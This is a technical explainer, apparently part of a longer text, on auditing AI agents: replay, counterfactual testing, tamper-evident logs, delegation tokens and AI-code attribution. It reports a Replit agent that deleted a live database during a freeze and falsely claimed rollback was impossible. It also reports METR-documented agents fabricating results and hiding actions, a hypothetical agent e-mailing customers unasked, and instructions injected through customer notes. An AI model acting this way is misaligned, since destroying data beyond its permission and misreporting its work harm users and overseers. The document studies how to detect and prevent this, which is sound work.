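| 1 | Clock | Today's date | 2026-10-01 |
| 2 | Model | The instruction and the date | Call `find_dormant` with cut-off 2024-10-01 |
| 3 | Tool | `find_dormant`, cut-off 2024-10-01 | A list of 412 accounts |

A week later, the colleague replays the run without running a model or querying the database. In step 1, the program looks up the date and gets 1 October, not 8 October. In step 2, it therefore builds exactly the same request for the model as before and gets the stored tool call. That call matches the request in step 3, so the program gets the old list and prints "412 accounts to review", whatever the database contains now.

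If the developer had forgotten to mark the clock as a boundary, the request in step 2 would contain 8 October and fail to match, although the mistake was in step 1. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system whose strict replay mode catches such mistakes. Code that reads the clock directly passes in the system's permissive mode but fails in strict mode, which identifies the event at fault.

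The sketch checks both the position and the content of each request. SymTrace, a system for studying failures in groups of cooperating agents, does the same (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Repair or Resample?*). The system in *The Log is the Agent* looks up answers by content. It finds a model's answer by a hash of the entire request, including the model's name and the tool descriptions. Content alone can't distinguish two identical requests, which matters if an agent asks twice whether a job has finished and gets "no" and then "yes".

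*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) instead identifies each call by the boundary's name and a count, so the third model call gets the third stored answer. This handles repeated questions and detects any extra or missing call. It doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if the number under each name stays the same.

### When no stored answer matches

Suppose the developer learns that some customers log in only through the mobile app. She changes the third step so that the tool counts those logins too:

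```python
accounts = cross("tool", {**call, "app_logins": True}, run_tool)
```

The first two steps replay as before. The third request now has an extra argument, so the program stops and reports that it has no stored answer for it. The record contains the accounts without a recent website login, but on 1 October nobody asked which accounts had no recent login of either kind.

Stopping at a mismatch is the safest response. SymTrace stops at the first one and doesn't search further ahead in the record for a better match. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, NovaFabric's replay also stops by default, and it treats an unused stored answer as a mismatch. The drawback is that the developer learns only that her change altered the request, not what the new code would do with the answer.

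The software could instead return the closest stored answer. Here that would be the old list of 412 accounts, and a test based on it would pass even if some of those customers use the app every day. Matching by name and count would return the same list, because the changed request is still the first tool call. The roadmap for agrepl, a command-line tool for replaying agents, includes "fuzzy" matching. Loose matching makes sense for details such as a timestamp in a web request, but not for the arguments of a query.

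Another option is to send the unmatched request to the live system. In its update mode, *SnapshotAgent*, a web request recorder for the JavaScript environment Node.js, replays the responses it has and records any that are missing. In the accounts example, the new query would then combine the cut-off date from 1 October with logins from the following week. If the unmatched request were an update rather than a query, it could close real accounts. NovaFabric therefore requires the user to give separate permission for live tool calls that read, write, have external effects or have effects of unknown type.

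The developer's best choice is to run the new query on the backup from the night before the original run. This answers her question with nearly the right data and puts no customer at risk. Khatchadourian recommends choosing such a setup before the experiment, because a fixed list of answers is not enough once the agent makes different requests. If the tools can change the backup copy, the developer also has to reset it between attempts.

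### What a faithful replay establishes

If the replay finishes without a mismatch, the colleague knows that this version of the harness, given the recorded answers, makes the recorded requests and prints 412. Replaying is also useful for finding bugs in the harness. For example, if the harness passes on only the first 400 accounts when the tool returns 412, it will do so in every replay, and she can follow the code line by line.

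Luan and colleagues state the conditions for this guarantee. The code, settings and starting state must be the same, and the software must behave deterministically between boundaries. The record must include every input that affects the run, even the order in which parallel steps ran. The system must also check each request before it returns a stored answer.

Missing inputs can be hard to spot. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a case from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. Two reconstructions of a run made calls with identical arguments and got the same status codes, but the database contents differed because the random number generator was in a different state. When the researchers aligned the generators, the contents matched. This was one case with two attempts per setup, but it shows why anyone who claims a faithful replay should say which data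 they compared and at what point in the run.

Even a perfect replay doesn't show that the stored answers were true. If the database had the wrong login date for a customer, or if someone has edited the record since, the harness processes the false value as it would a correct one. The replay also gives no evidence that the model would make the same choice again, because the model never runs. Nor can it undo what the original run did. Replaying the account closures doesn't reopen any accounts, and replaying an e-mail doesn't resend or recall it.

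### What four systems guarantee

Besides agrepl, Chronicle and NovaFabric, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that returns an agent to an earlier point and lets it continue from there. The four systems make different promises:

| System | What executes | Guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrepl | The agent program, with network answers from the record | No outbound network traffic | A network recording doesn't include local files or the clock |
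| Chronicle | Chosen boundaries live, the rest from the record | An error if the number of calls to a recorded boundary changes | Boundaries that the developer didn't mark |
| NovaFabric, "mocked" mode | The recorded command, with model answers and some tool results from the record | By default, an error at any mismatch | Network connections are reported but not blocked |
| AgentRewind | Only the steps after the chosen checkpoint | The agent's context and workspace files as they were at the checkpoint | Changes outside the workspace |

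agrepl places a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the network. Developers don't have to change the agent's code, whatever language it uses. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, reports 250 replays across five workloads, with perfect fidelity and a median reduction of 98.3% in the time per step. Both results largely follow from the design, since a lookup returns the same answer every time and is much faster than a model. The approach suits agents that work through web services. It is less suitable for the account script, which reads its database from a local file. That query never reaches the network, so the proxy has no answer to store.

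Chronicle's main purpose is to turn an incident into a test. In one of its six examples, a trading agent gets a request to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the tool treats the figure as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit on the value of an order. To test the fix, Chronicle takes the model's original answer from the record and runs the new tool code live with the same bad arguments. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the new one. If the tool's result also came from the record, the new code would never run and the test would fail whether or not the fix worked.

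The other incidents include an oversized refund, a payment to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the test rejected the faulty tool and accepted the repaired one. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". The cut-point tests caught 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. Tests that served every answer from the record caught none. Of the 141 changes the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. A company would need recordings of several different incidents to test a tool thoroughly.

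Recording added 23 microseconds per boundary crossing, while a call to a small model on a laptop took about three seconds. Twenty full replays of each incident were identical. However, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used a deterministic stand-in for the model. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would catch in a real company. Chronicle also can't yet record parallel tool calls, and a live tool that deletes files has to run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system.

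NovaFabric has several replay modes because Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not promise that hosted models will repeat their answers exactly. In the October 2026 version, the "forensic" mode only displays the record, and the "mocked" mode reruns the original command with stored answers. The "exact" mode runs nothing and reports whether the run meets certain conditions for repetition, such as a seed on every model call. A month earlier, his evaluation paper described "exact" as a mode that repeats the run with the same model. An auditor who hears that a run passed "exact replay" should ask which version of the software was used.

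In that evaluation, Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten runs in mocked mode. None made a live model call, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The others stalled because that version stored the tools' results without serving them, so the tool calls went to real machines on the network. The replay's report wrongly counted these calls as served from the record. He has since corrected the count, and the October version can serve results for some kinds of tool, but he has not repeated the evaluation. The October version also can't serve results recorded only as hashes, so a company that hashes tool results to protect customers' data can't use this kind of replay.

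AgentRewind lets an agent recover from mistakes during a run. Before each model decision, it saves the model's context and tracks changes to the workspace files. An agent that gets stuck chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the files and context, adds the note and lets the agent continue with a live model. It reads the earlier steps from the log instead of executing them again, so any messages they sent don't go out twice.

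Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them and GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Both did better with AgentRewind than with any alternative tested, including a fresh start with notes from earlier attempts. But after each submission, the test software reported the first requirement the agent had failed, and few agents get such reliable feedback at work. AgentRewind also could restore the 412 accounts only if the database file was in the agent's workspace, and it couldn't take back an e-mail.

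### Combining stored answers with live ones

When part of a run is replayed from the record and the rest is live, the recorded results may not match the state of the live system. Suppose the colleague restores the backup and replays the account closures from the record, then lets the agent check the result live. The stored answer reports a successful update, but the replay didn't change the restored database, so the check finds all 412 accounts still open. The agent may conclude that the update failed and run it again.

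Luan and colleagues point out that a stored success message doesn't recreate the change it reports. Whoever replays the run can avoid this problem by executing the update on the restored copy, or by starting from a copy saved just after the original update.

Their experiments also show how much a live continuation can vary. They collected 536 failed runs from three agent frameworks, all using the same model at temperature zero. Complete re-runs reproduced the failure 67.97% of the time. Replaying each run up to the point of failure and then continuing live raised this to 80.78%. In most cases the replayed part was two or three events long. When it had at least nine events, the advantage over a complete re-run was about 26 percentage points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors.

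### Changing one answer to find a cause

Suppose the agent also e-mailed all 412 customers without being asked. Earlier in the run, it had read a support note saying that customers like a warning before their accounts close. The transcript shows that the agent read the note before sending the e-mails, but not whether the note caused it to send them.

Researchers often explain agent failures from transcripts alone, but *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such explanations show only correlation. Two language models classified the methods in its survey of 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored an intermediate state and continued the same agent from it, and the other found three. Models are also poor at identifying the faulty step by reading a transcript. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reports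 a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark and notes that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where the agent decided on it.

The colleague can test the note's effect with counterfactual replay. They replay the run up to the point where the agent read the note, replace the note with a neutral one, and let the agent continue live with a mail server that delivers nothing. This works only if the replay tool passes the replacement to the running agent. In NovaFabric's experimental version, a changed model answer reaches the program, but a changed tool result alters only the new record.

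If the agent sends no e-mails with the replacement note, the original note may still not be the cause. The agent might send e-mails in only half of its runs even with the original note, so replacing it would appear to work half the time even if it made no difference. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, three continuations from an identical history gave three different answers. They also re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

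The colleague therefore needs several continuations with each version of the note. Suppose the agent sends e-mails in 14 of 20 continuations with the original note and in 3 of 20 with the neutral one. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 80. That is good evidence that the original note made the e-mails more likely, although the agent sometimes sent them without it. One continuation is enough only if everything after the changed answer is deterministic software.

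*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a weaker test. It tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one turns failure into success. This is reasonable when a deterministic program computes the rest of the run. But if a live model generates the rest and succeeds 20% of the time regardless of the step, a test with five replacements would count the step as a cause by luck in 67% of cases (1 − 0.8^5). Even a real improvement shows only that a different step could have prevented the failure, not that the original step was unusual or wrong.

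Shah's method continues the run many times and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. It can also divide responsibility between steps that matter only in combination. In a test on an artificial model with two such steps, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave almost nothing to a third, irrelevant step. The tests were simulations with known causes, so they check the calculation but don't show how well the method works on real agents.

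The same caution applies to repairs. When Luan and colleagues re-ran their failed cases up to three times without guidance, 6.90% succeeded. In one of these, the agent had to find how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve. It gave the accepted answer, 30%, but based it on general patterns because it hadn't found the data. Replaying to a suspicious step and continuing with a specific instruction fixed 20.15% of the failed cases in one attempt. The researchers tested the choice of step and the instruction together, so they can't say how much each contributed.

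Testing every step of a 50-step run would take 2,000 continuations, 20 with each of the two versions of the answer at each step. The colleague should therefore use the transcript to pick two or three likely causes and test only those.

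## How far a record can be trusted

Suppose the log shows that the colleague approved the closure of 412 accounts at 13:58, but she says she approved only 390. Somebody may have edited the entry since. The harness may have failed to log a later message in which she withdrew 22 of the accounts. Or the entry may have been false from the start, because the harness logged the length of the wrong list. An auditor has to ask whether anyone altered the record, whether it is complete, and whether it was true when the harness wrote it. Cryptography helps a lot with the first question but very little with the other two.

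### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each log entry to all the entries before it. Each hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

```
h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)
```

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. Suppose the colleague's entry originally gave 390 accounts. With invented and shortened hashes, the log looks like this:

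| i | Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:40, manager: deactivate every account unused for two years | H(h_0 ‖ e_1) | 7d20 |
| 2 | 13:58, colleague: approved, 390 accounts | H(7d20 ‖ e_2) | c41b |
| 3 | 14:02, harness: script run, 412 accounts inactive | H(c41b ‖ e_3) | 09fe |

Someone now changes 390 to 412 so that the approval matches the closures. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets e877 instead of c41b. The editor can hide this by storing e877 as the second hash, but then the third hash no longer matches, because H(e877 ‖ e_3) is not 09fe.

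The editor can recalculate the third hash too. This Python code builds the chain when the harness writes the log, and rebuilds it just as easily after an edit:

```python
from hashlib import sha256
h, hashes = bytes(32), []        # h_0 is 32 zero bytes
for e in entries:
    h = sha256(h + e).digest()
    hashes.append(h)
```

The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a false one that passes every check.

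Deleting entries from the end of the log doesn't even require a calculation. Without the third entry, the log contains an instruction and an approval with correct hashes, and nothing in it shows that the script ever ran. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports the same weakness in a system for agents from different organisations. In a short test, the system's signed chain exposed changed entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

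The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere the editor can't reach. If the harness sends 09fe to an outside auditor at 14:03, he can later check that the third entry still has that hash. One hash is enough because it depends on every entry up to that point. It doesn't protect later entries, so the harness must keep sending new hashes.

### Signatures

A digital signature adds a private key to the calculation. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one, so someone who edits the log without the private key can no longer rebuild it to pass the check. But if the harness keeps the key, whoever controls the harness can sign a false version, including the company that runs it. Signatures on individual entries also don't reveal that the last few entries are missing.

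Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. The ranking is only a rough guide, because these measures guard against different people. An append-only store run by another department can stop an engineer from deleting entries, while a signed chain does not if both the file and the key are on the engineer's machine.

Some model providers also sign parts of their models' output. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs the reasoning Claude writes before an answer, and Google signs both reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. When a program sends this signed output back in a later request, the provider can check that nobody has changed it. An outside auditor can't use these signatures to verify independently which model made a tool call.

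### Merkle trees and anchoring

To check a chain, the auditor needs every entry, which is awkward if he should see only one. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d:

```
root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )
```

To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the company discloses that entry, d and H(a ‖ b). The auditor calculates c from the entry, then the hashes above it up to the root. If the log had a separate entry for each of the 412 accounts, nine hashes would be enough to prove to a customer that her entry was in it, without showing her anyone else's.

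The auditor still needs a root that the company can't change. Anchoring means placing the root, or a hash derived from it, with an outside party or on a public ledger. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a design that combines all these methods. Their recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each group of, for example, 100 events, which they call an epoch. It then combines the tree's root, M_t, with the previous epoch's result:

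```
R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))
```

The recorder publishes R_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The events' contents stay off the blockchain. Each event is encrypted with its own key, so the company can show an auditor some events without revealing the rest.

To test the design, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of attempts that each version detected:

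| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. A second history is a complete alternative log that branches off from the real one, so that the customer might see one version and a regulator another. Both versions are internally consistent, so only comparison with the published hashes exposes the false one. The perfect scores for Merkle trees apply only to tampering that leaves the other hashes unchanged, because also rebuilding the trees would create a second history. The results follow from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype implements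 it correctly.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate from measured usage and assumed prices that anchoring 100,000 events costs $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

An attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite anything the recorder hasn't yet anchored. With epochs of 100 events and one event per second, that could be the last 100 seconds. The account run makes only a few tool calls, so on a quiet day an epoch might take hours to fill, leaving its entries unanchored until then unless the recorder also publishes at fixed times. The attacker can also write anything in new entries. And if the company loses the log or refuses to disclose it, the published hash shows only that a log existed.

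Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They suggest that a timestamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper when the parties already trust the same outside service. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents, likewise anchors its chained log with timestamps. A blockchain is most useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on whom to trust, although Bindschaedler and colleagues haven't tested it against the alternatives.

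### Actions that never reach the log

If the agent e-mails 412 customers by a route that the harness doesn't log, the record's hash chain remains unbroken and the published hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee the integrity of events that reach the recorder, but they explicitly don't aim to guarantee that every event reaches it.

One way to reduce the gap is to make tool calls pass through a checkpoint that logs them before they run. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one such checkpoint, Aegis, which patches the library that the agent's program uses to call the model. When the model requests a tool, Aegis pauses the program, searches the arguments for 22 patterns that suggest an attack, and applies the company's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. Aegis signs the record of each decision and adds it to a hash chain. In a test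 of 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

Yuan and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set they compiled. It also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing "OR", which also appears in a common type of attack. Aegis might therefore block a legitimate query for accounts with an old login date or no login date.

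The 48 attacks came from published lists and earlier benchmarks, and they used the kinds of known technique that the patterns target. The perfect score shows that the rules work on such attacks. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The rate in use could be much higher, because attackers can read the open-source patterns and avoid them. The test categories also leave out harmful actions that look ordinary. For example, the command to run the account script is the same whether the query inside selects the right accounts or the wrong ones. The three measurements cover blocking, delay and false alarms, so they provide little evidence about the log.

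Aegis detects only calls that go through the patched library. When the harness runs the account script, Aegis can log that one call but not the 412 changes the script makes. If the script also contacted a mail server directly, the log wouldn't show the messages.

Recording inside the operating system can catch more, because a script normally has to ask the kernel to open a file or a network connection, whichever library it uses. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for high-performance computers, also called AEGIS, that captures these requests and has a separate central verifier keep the log. These records are less informative, however. They might show that the script wrote to `customers.db`, but not that it closed a particular customer's account.

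An auditor can also compare records from different systems. If the mail server logged 412 messages at 14:03 and the harness logged none, the harness's log is incomplete. But agreement between two records means little if the agent could edit both. In Yuan and colleagues' opening example, an instruction hidden in customer feedback leads an agent to send a query deleting a table called `audit_log`. A log table inside `customers.db` would be at the same risk, because the agent can write to that database. The harness should instead use credentials that the agent never receives to send its entries to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no edits.

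### Entries that were false when written

A complete and unaltered log can still contain false statements, so the auditor has to know how the harness obtained each fact. For the account closures, the harness's own database query is better evidence than the agent's final message or the script's output.

If the auditor runs this query a month later and finds 409 of the accounts inactive, the original entry may have been wrong, or staff may have reopened three accounts since. He can tell which only if the database keeps a history of changes or the harness checked the accounts right after the run.

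An outside timestamp shows that an entry existed by 14:05, but not that the colleague approved at 13:58, or at all. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to the specific action. If the colleague signs the exact list of accounts with her own key, the auditor can determine whether she approved 390 or 412 accounts without relying on the harness's description.

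### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. During a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state wouldn't work.

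The agent was wrong that the data could not be recovered. Nolan and Gizmodo report that Lemkin recovered it himself, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university's blog post, credits Replit. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which describes rollback as covering database changes, so Lemkin had reason to doubt the agent's claim and a way to test it.

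Other parts of the agent's account were harder to dismiss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes screenshots in which the agent named the command it had run without permission and said it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. An investigator could check the command against a log of actions, but the log could not confirm the panic, and the model may have produced a plausible explanation because Lemkin asked for one.

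According to a report from The Register kept by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin also complained that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Showing that a table holds the right data therefore requires matching its contents against a trusted copy, not just checking that it contains records.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. NDTV reported that Masad promised to refund him and carry out a postmortem. Lemkin told Nolan that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

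Agents in more than one product have given false accounts of their work. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published a report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some of these, agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The count doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but the incidents are a good reason not to let an agent write the only record of its work.

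### Reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text comes from the same model as the answer and may not mention everything that influenced the choice. Suppose the agent wrote "customers like a warning before their accounts close" just before it e-mailed all 412 of them. It may have sent the e-mails for that reason, or it may have sent them anyway. Counterfactual replay is a better test of this than the explanation. The provider's signature doesn't help, because it shows only that the model wrote the text.

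Researchers treat a model's reasoning text differently depending on what they need it for. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder because it varies between providers and model versions, it may expose private information or intellectual property, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. They instead record the action the model proposed. METR, by contrast, wants investigations of serious incidents to examine how the agent's reasoning developed and whether the agent took steps to deceive people.

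An auditor can reasonably use an agent's reasoning text as a lead. If the agent wrote that it would skip the approval step, the auditor knows which entries to check first. He still has to check whether the agent skipped the step even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Software could automate some of these checks, and Yuan and colleagues list comparing a model's reasoning with its actual tool calls as future work.

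### When the log is missing

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is a text that several agents wrote together, such as a report pasted into an e-mail. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes implicit execution tracing, a method for working out which agent wrote which part. While each agent writes, software uses that agent's secret key to shift the agent's word choices slightly. An auditor who holds all the keys later scans the text and finds the key that best fits each passage. In tests on two sets of maths problems, the shifts had no clear effect on the accuracy of the answers.

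With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that tried to divide up the text by reading it got less than 33% right.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is harder. The researchers used three search methods on conversations between agents, first with the agents' names in place and then with the names removed. In a third test, they kept the names but scrambled the boundaries between messages. The ranges show how often the three search methods named the right agent:

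| State of the conversation | Without tracing | With tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with names | 35% to 54% | 33% to 54% |
| Names removed | 0% to 4% | 22% to 24% |
| Boundaries scrambled | 25% to 34% | 35% to 37% |

Tracing therefore recovers part of the information lost with the names. But even with a complete conversation, the best method identified the wrong agent almost half the time, so none of these results is enough on its own to assign blame. Finding the step that caused the failure was harder still. With the names removed, tracing raised the success rate only from 3–10% to 4–15%.

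The method also has to be set up in advance, because every agent must use a key while it writes. A company can't arrange this for a hosted model unless the provider allows it. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers don't claim that it withstands deliberate removal or forgery. If two agents wrote a report on the account closures, tracing might show which of them wrote "412 accounts deactivated", but not whether the accounts were closed.

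The company can compare the previous night's backup with the current database and list every account whose status changed, but the list won't distinguish the agent's changes from those staff made the same day. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues warn that recovery after the fact can't add information that nobody captured or repair an altered record. If no system recorded the colleague's approval and she no longer remembers which list she saw, the auditor can't establish what she approved.

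## Tracing code and actions to the models and people responsible

Suppose a customer who uses only the mobile app finds that the company has closed her account as "unused". The log shows that an agent closed it, but the agent can't compensate her or decide what "unused" should mean next time. The auditor still has to find out which people and programs contributed to the closure, and who could have prevented it.

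This takes longer when agents delegate work to each other. In a larger version of the company's system, the manager gives her instruction to a planning agent, which passes the task to a database agent. The database now runs on a server that logs which login made each change. The auditor starts with the account and works backwards:

| Link | What the auditor finds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Login `accounts-writer` set 8214 to "inactive" at 14:02 | Database log |
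| Tool | `run_script` ran `deactivate.py`, version 3f9c, at that moment | Harness log |
| Service account (a login for software) | `accounts-writer` belongs to the database agent alone | Company's list of logins |
| Agent | The database agent wrote a query that checks website logins | Transcript of run 31 |
| Delegating agent | The planning agent asked for "accounts with no website login since 1 October 2024" | Transcript of run 30 |
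| Person who asked | The manager wrote "Deactivate every account unused for two years" | Transcript of run 30 |
| Person who approved | The colleague approved a list of 412 accounts at 13:58 | Approval entry |

The planning agent introduced the mistake when it replaced "unused" with "no website login". The database agent did what the planning agent asked. The manager's wording made the error possible, and the colleague approved a list that didn't show app use. If the company corrects only the script, the planning agent may make the same substitution in its next task.

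A gap in the log can prevent an auditor from tracing an action back to its source. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an online service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an auditor can identify the program that made it, but not the agent that started the task or how the add-on came to be involved.

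### When an agent uses a person's login

If the manager lets the agent use her login, the database log shows her name beside all 412 closures. If she also closed an account by hand that afternoon, nobody can tell from the log which closure was hers. She could blame the agent for her own mistake, or be blamed for one the agent made. The agent also gains all her permissions, perhaps including the power to issue refunds. If an administrator changes the password to stop the agent, she is locked out too.

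Similar confusion arises when several programs share a service account. If the nightly billing job also used `accounts-writer`, the auditor would have to match times in two logs to work out which program closed account 8214.

The company can avoid both problems by giving each agent its own identity and issuing a new credential for each run. A delegation token is a credential that also names the person or program for whom the agent is acting:

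```
on behalf of   operations manager
passed on by   planning agent, run 30
used by        database agent, run 31
allows         setting accounts on the approved list to "inactive"
expires        2026-10-01 14:15
```

The company's login server signs the token, so the agents can't change these fields. OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to accounts, has an extension for tokens that name both the person and the program acting on their behalf. An agent that delegates work should be able to pass on only permissions it already has, and preferably fewer. Here the database agent can close accounts on the list but can't issue refunds, even if the planning agent can.

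The short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. But with many kinds of token, anyone who holds a copy can use it until it expires. If the script prints the token into a shared log and another program uses it, the database will attribute that program's changes to the database agent.

### Permission and cause

Even an accurate record of permissions may not show what caused an action. Suppose a customer's support note contains "also close account 5107", and the database agent treats this as an instruction. The colleague approves the list of accounts without noticing the extra one. The token names the manager, although she never wanted account 5107 closed. The writer of the note may have caused the closure, despite having no permission to close anything.

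Nian and colleagues note that recent research on delegation deals with who is permitted to act, but that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved. They suggest that an auditor of such an outcome may need to reconstruct a network of interactions rather than a single chain. Counterfactual replay can test individual links, such as whether the sentence in the note led the agent to select account 5107.

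Responsibility also depends on what people should have done. The colleague didn't write the query, but she could have stopped the closures by rejecting the list. Whether she should have known about the app depends on her job and on what the company told her to check, and the agent's log won't contain either.

### Ways of marking AI-written code

A developer who finds the mistake in `deactivate.py` a year later has similar questions. Did a model write the query, what had someone asked it to do, and did the same model write other scripts with the same flaw? Git, the version control system most projects use, stores each set of changes as a commit with an author and a message. The message can end with structured lines called trailers:

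```
Add script to deactivate dormant accounts

Assisted-by: example-model
Session: run-31
Signed-off-by: A. Colleague <colleague@example.com>
```

Developers have several ways to mark a model's involvement, and each gives a later maintainer different information:

| Mark | What a maintainer can find out | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account as author | Which tool made the commit | Who gave the instruction |
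| Commit trailer | That a model helped, and sometimes which one | Which lines it wrote |
| Note in the request to merge the code | How the contributor used the model, in their own words | Anything they left out |
| Line-level record | Which model wrote which lines | Why it wrote them |
| Link to the session | The instructions, what the model read and what it tried | Changes made outside the session |

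Researchers use some of these marks to find AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) searched for `Co-authored-by` trailers and for the account names, author names and e-mail addresses that coding tools use. It found traces of 29 tools, but this kind of search misses code that someone copied from a chat window and committed under their own name.

Git can already show which commit last changed each line. A line-level format also records who or what wrote it, for example that a model wrote lines 14 to 21 in run 31 and a person wrote lines 22 to 30. The record has to refer to a particular version of the file, because inserting a line changes the number of every line below it. Even then, a line can have two authors. If a model writes `last_login < ?` and a person changes `<` to `<=`, the script will also close accounts last used on the cut-off date. A record that still credits the whole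 line to the model would wrongly attribute the person's edit to it.

A session link gives the maintainer the most information. From the transcript of run 31, she can see that the planning agent specified website logins, so she knows the script followed the request. The link is useless if the tool's provider has deleted the session or only the original developer can open it. The company can instead keep its own copy, with any passwords removed, and put the copy's hash in the commit so that a later reader can detect changes to the copy.

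Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed a simpler version for the Linux kernel. Contributors would name the tool in a `Generated-by` trailer and, where possible, include the prompt in the commit message. His stated aim was to let others learn which techniques work. The prompt alone may not explain a mistake, because it leaves out the files and tool results the model received.

### What open-source projects require

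In the documentation for version 7.0, the kernel's developers asked contributors to use a different trailer, `Assisted-by`, followed by the names of the agent and the model version. In a later version, they shortened this to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that a summit of about 30 maintainers agreed on 8 October 2026 to drop the trailer.

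The Linux kernel's current policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, has no attribution rule. An agent must not add a `Signed-off-by` line, because only a person can certify the right to submit the code. That person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that fixes a bug must disclose if it couldn't build or test the fix. This probably helps a reviewer more than the model's name would.

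Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. A passage from the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), suggests putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. A reviewer can then ask about it, but someone who later reads only the commit won't see it. Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, requires disclosure but, according to a message to the kernel mailing list, forbids contributors to list a model as co-author or add an "assisted-by" trailer.

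Other projects ban AI-written code. The operating system NetBSD, for example, has banned it since 2024, according to the Russian news article *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* that the Linux distribution Debian debated the question in early 2026 without reaching a decision.

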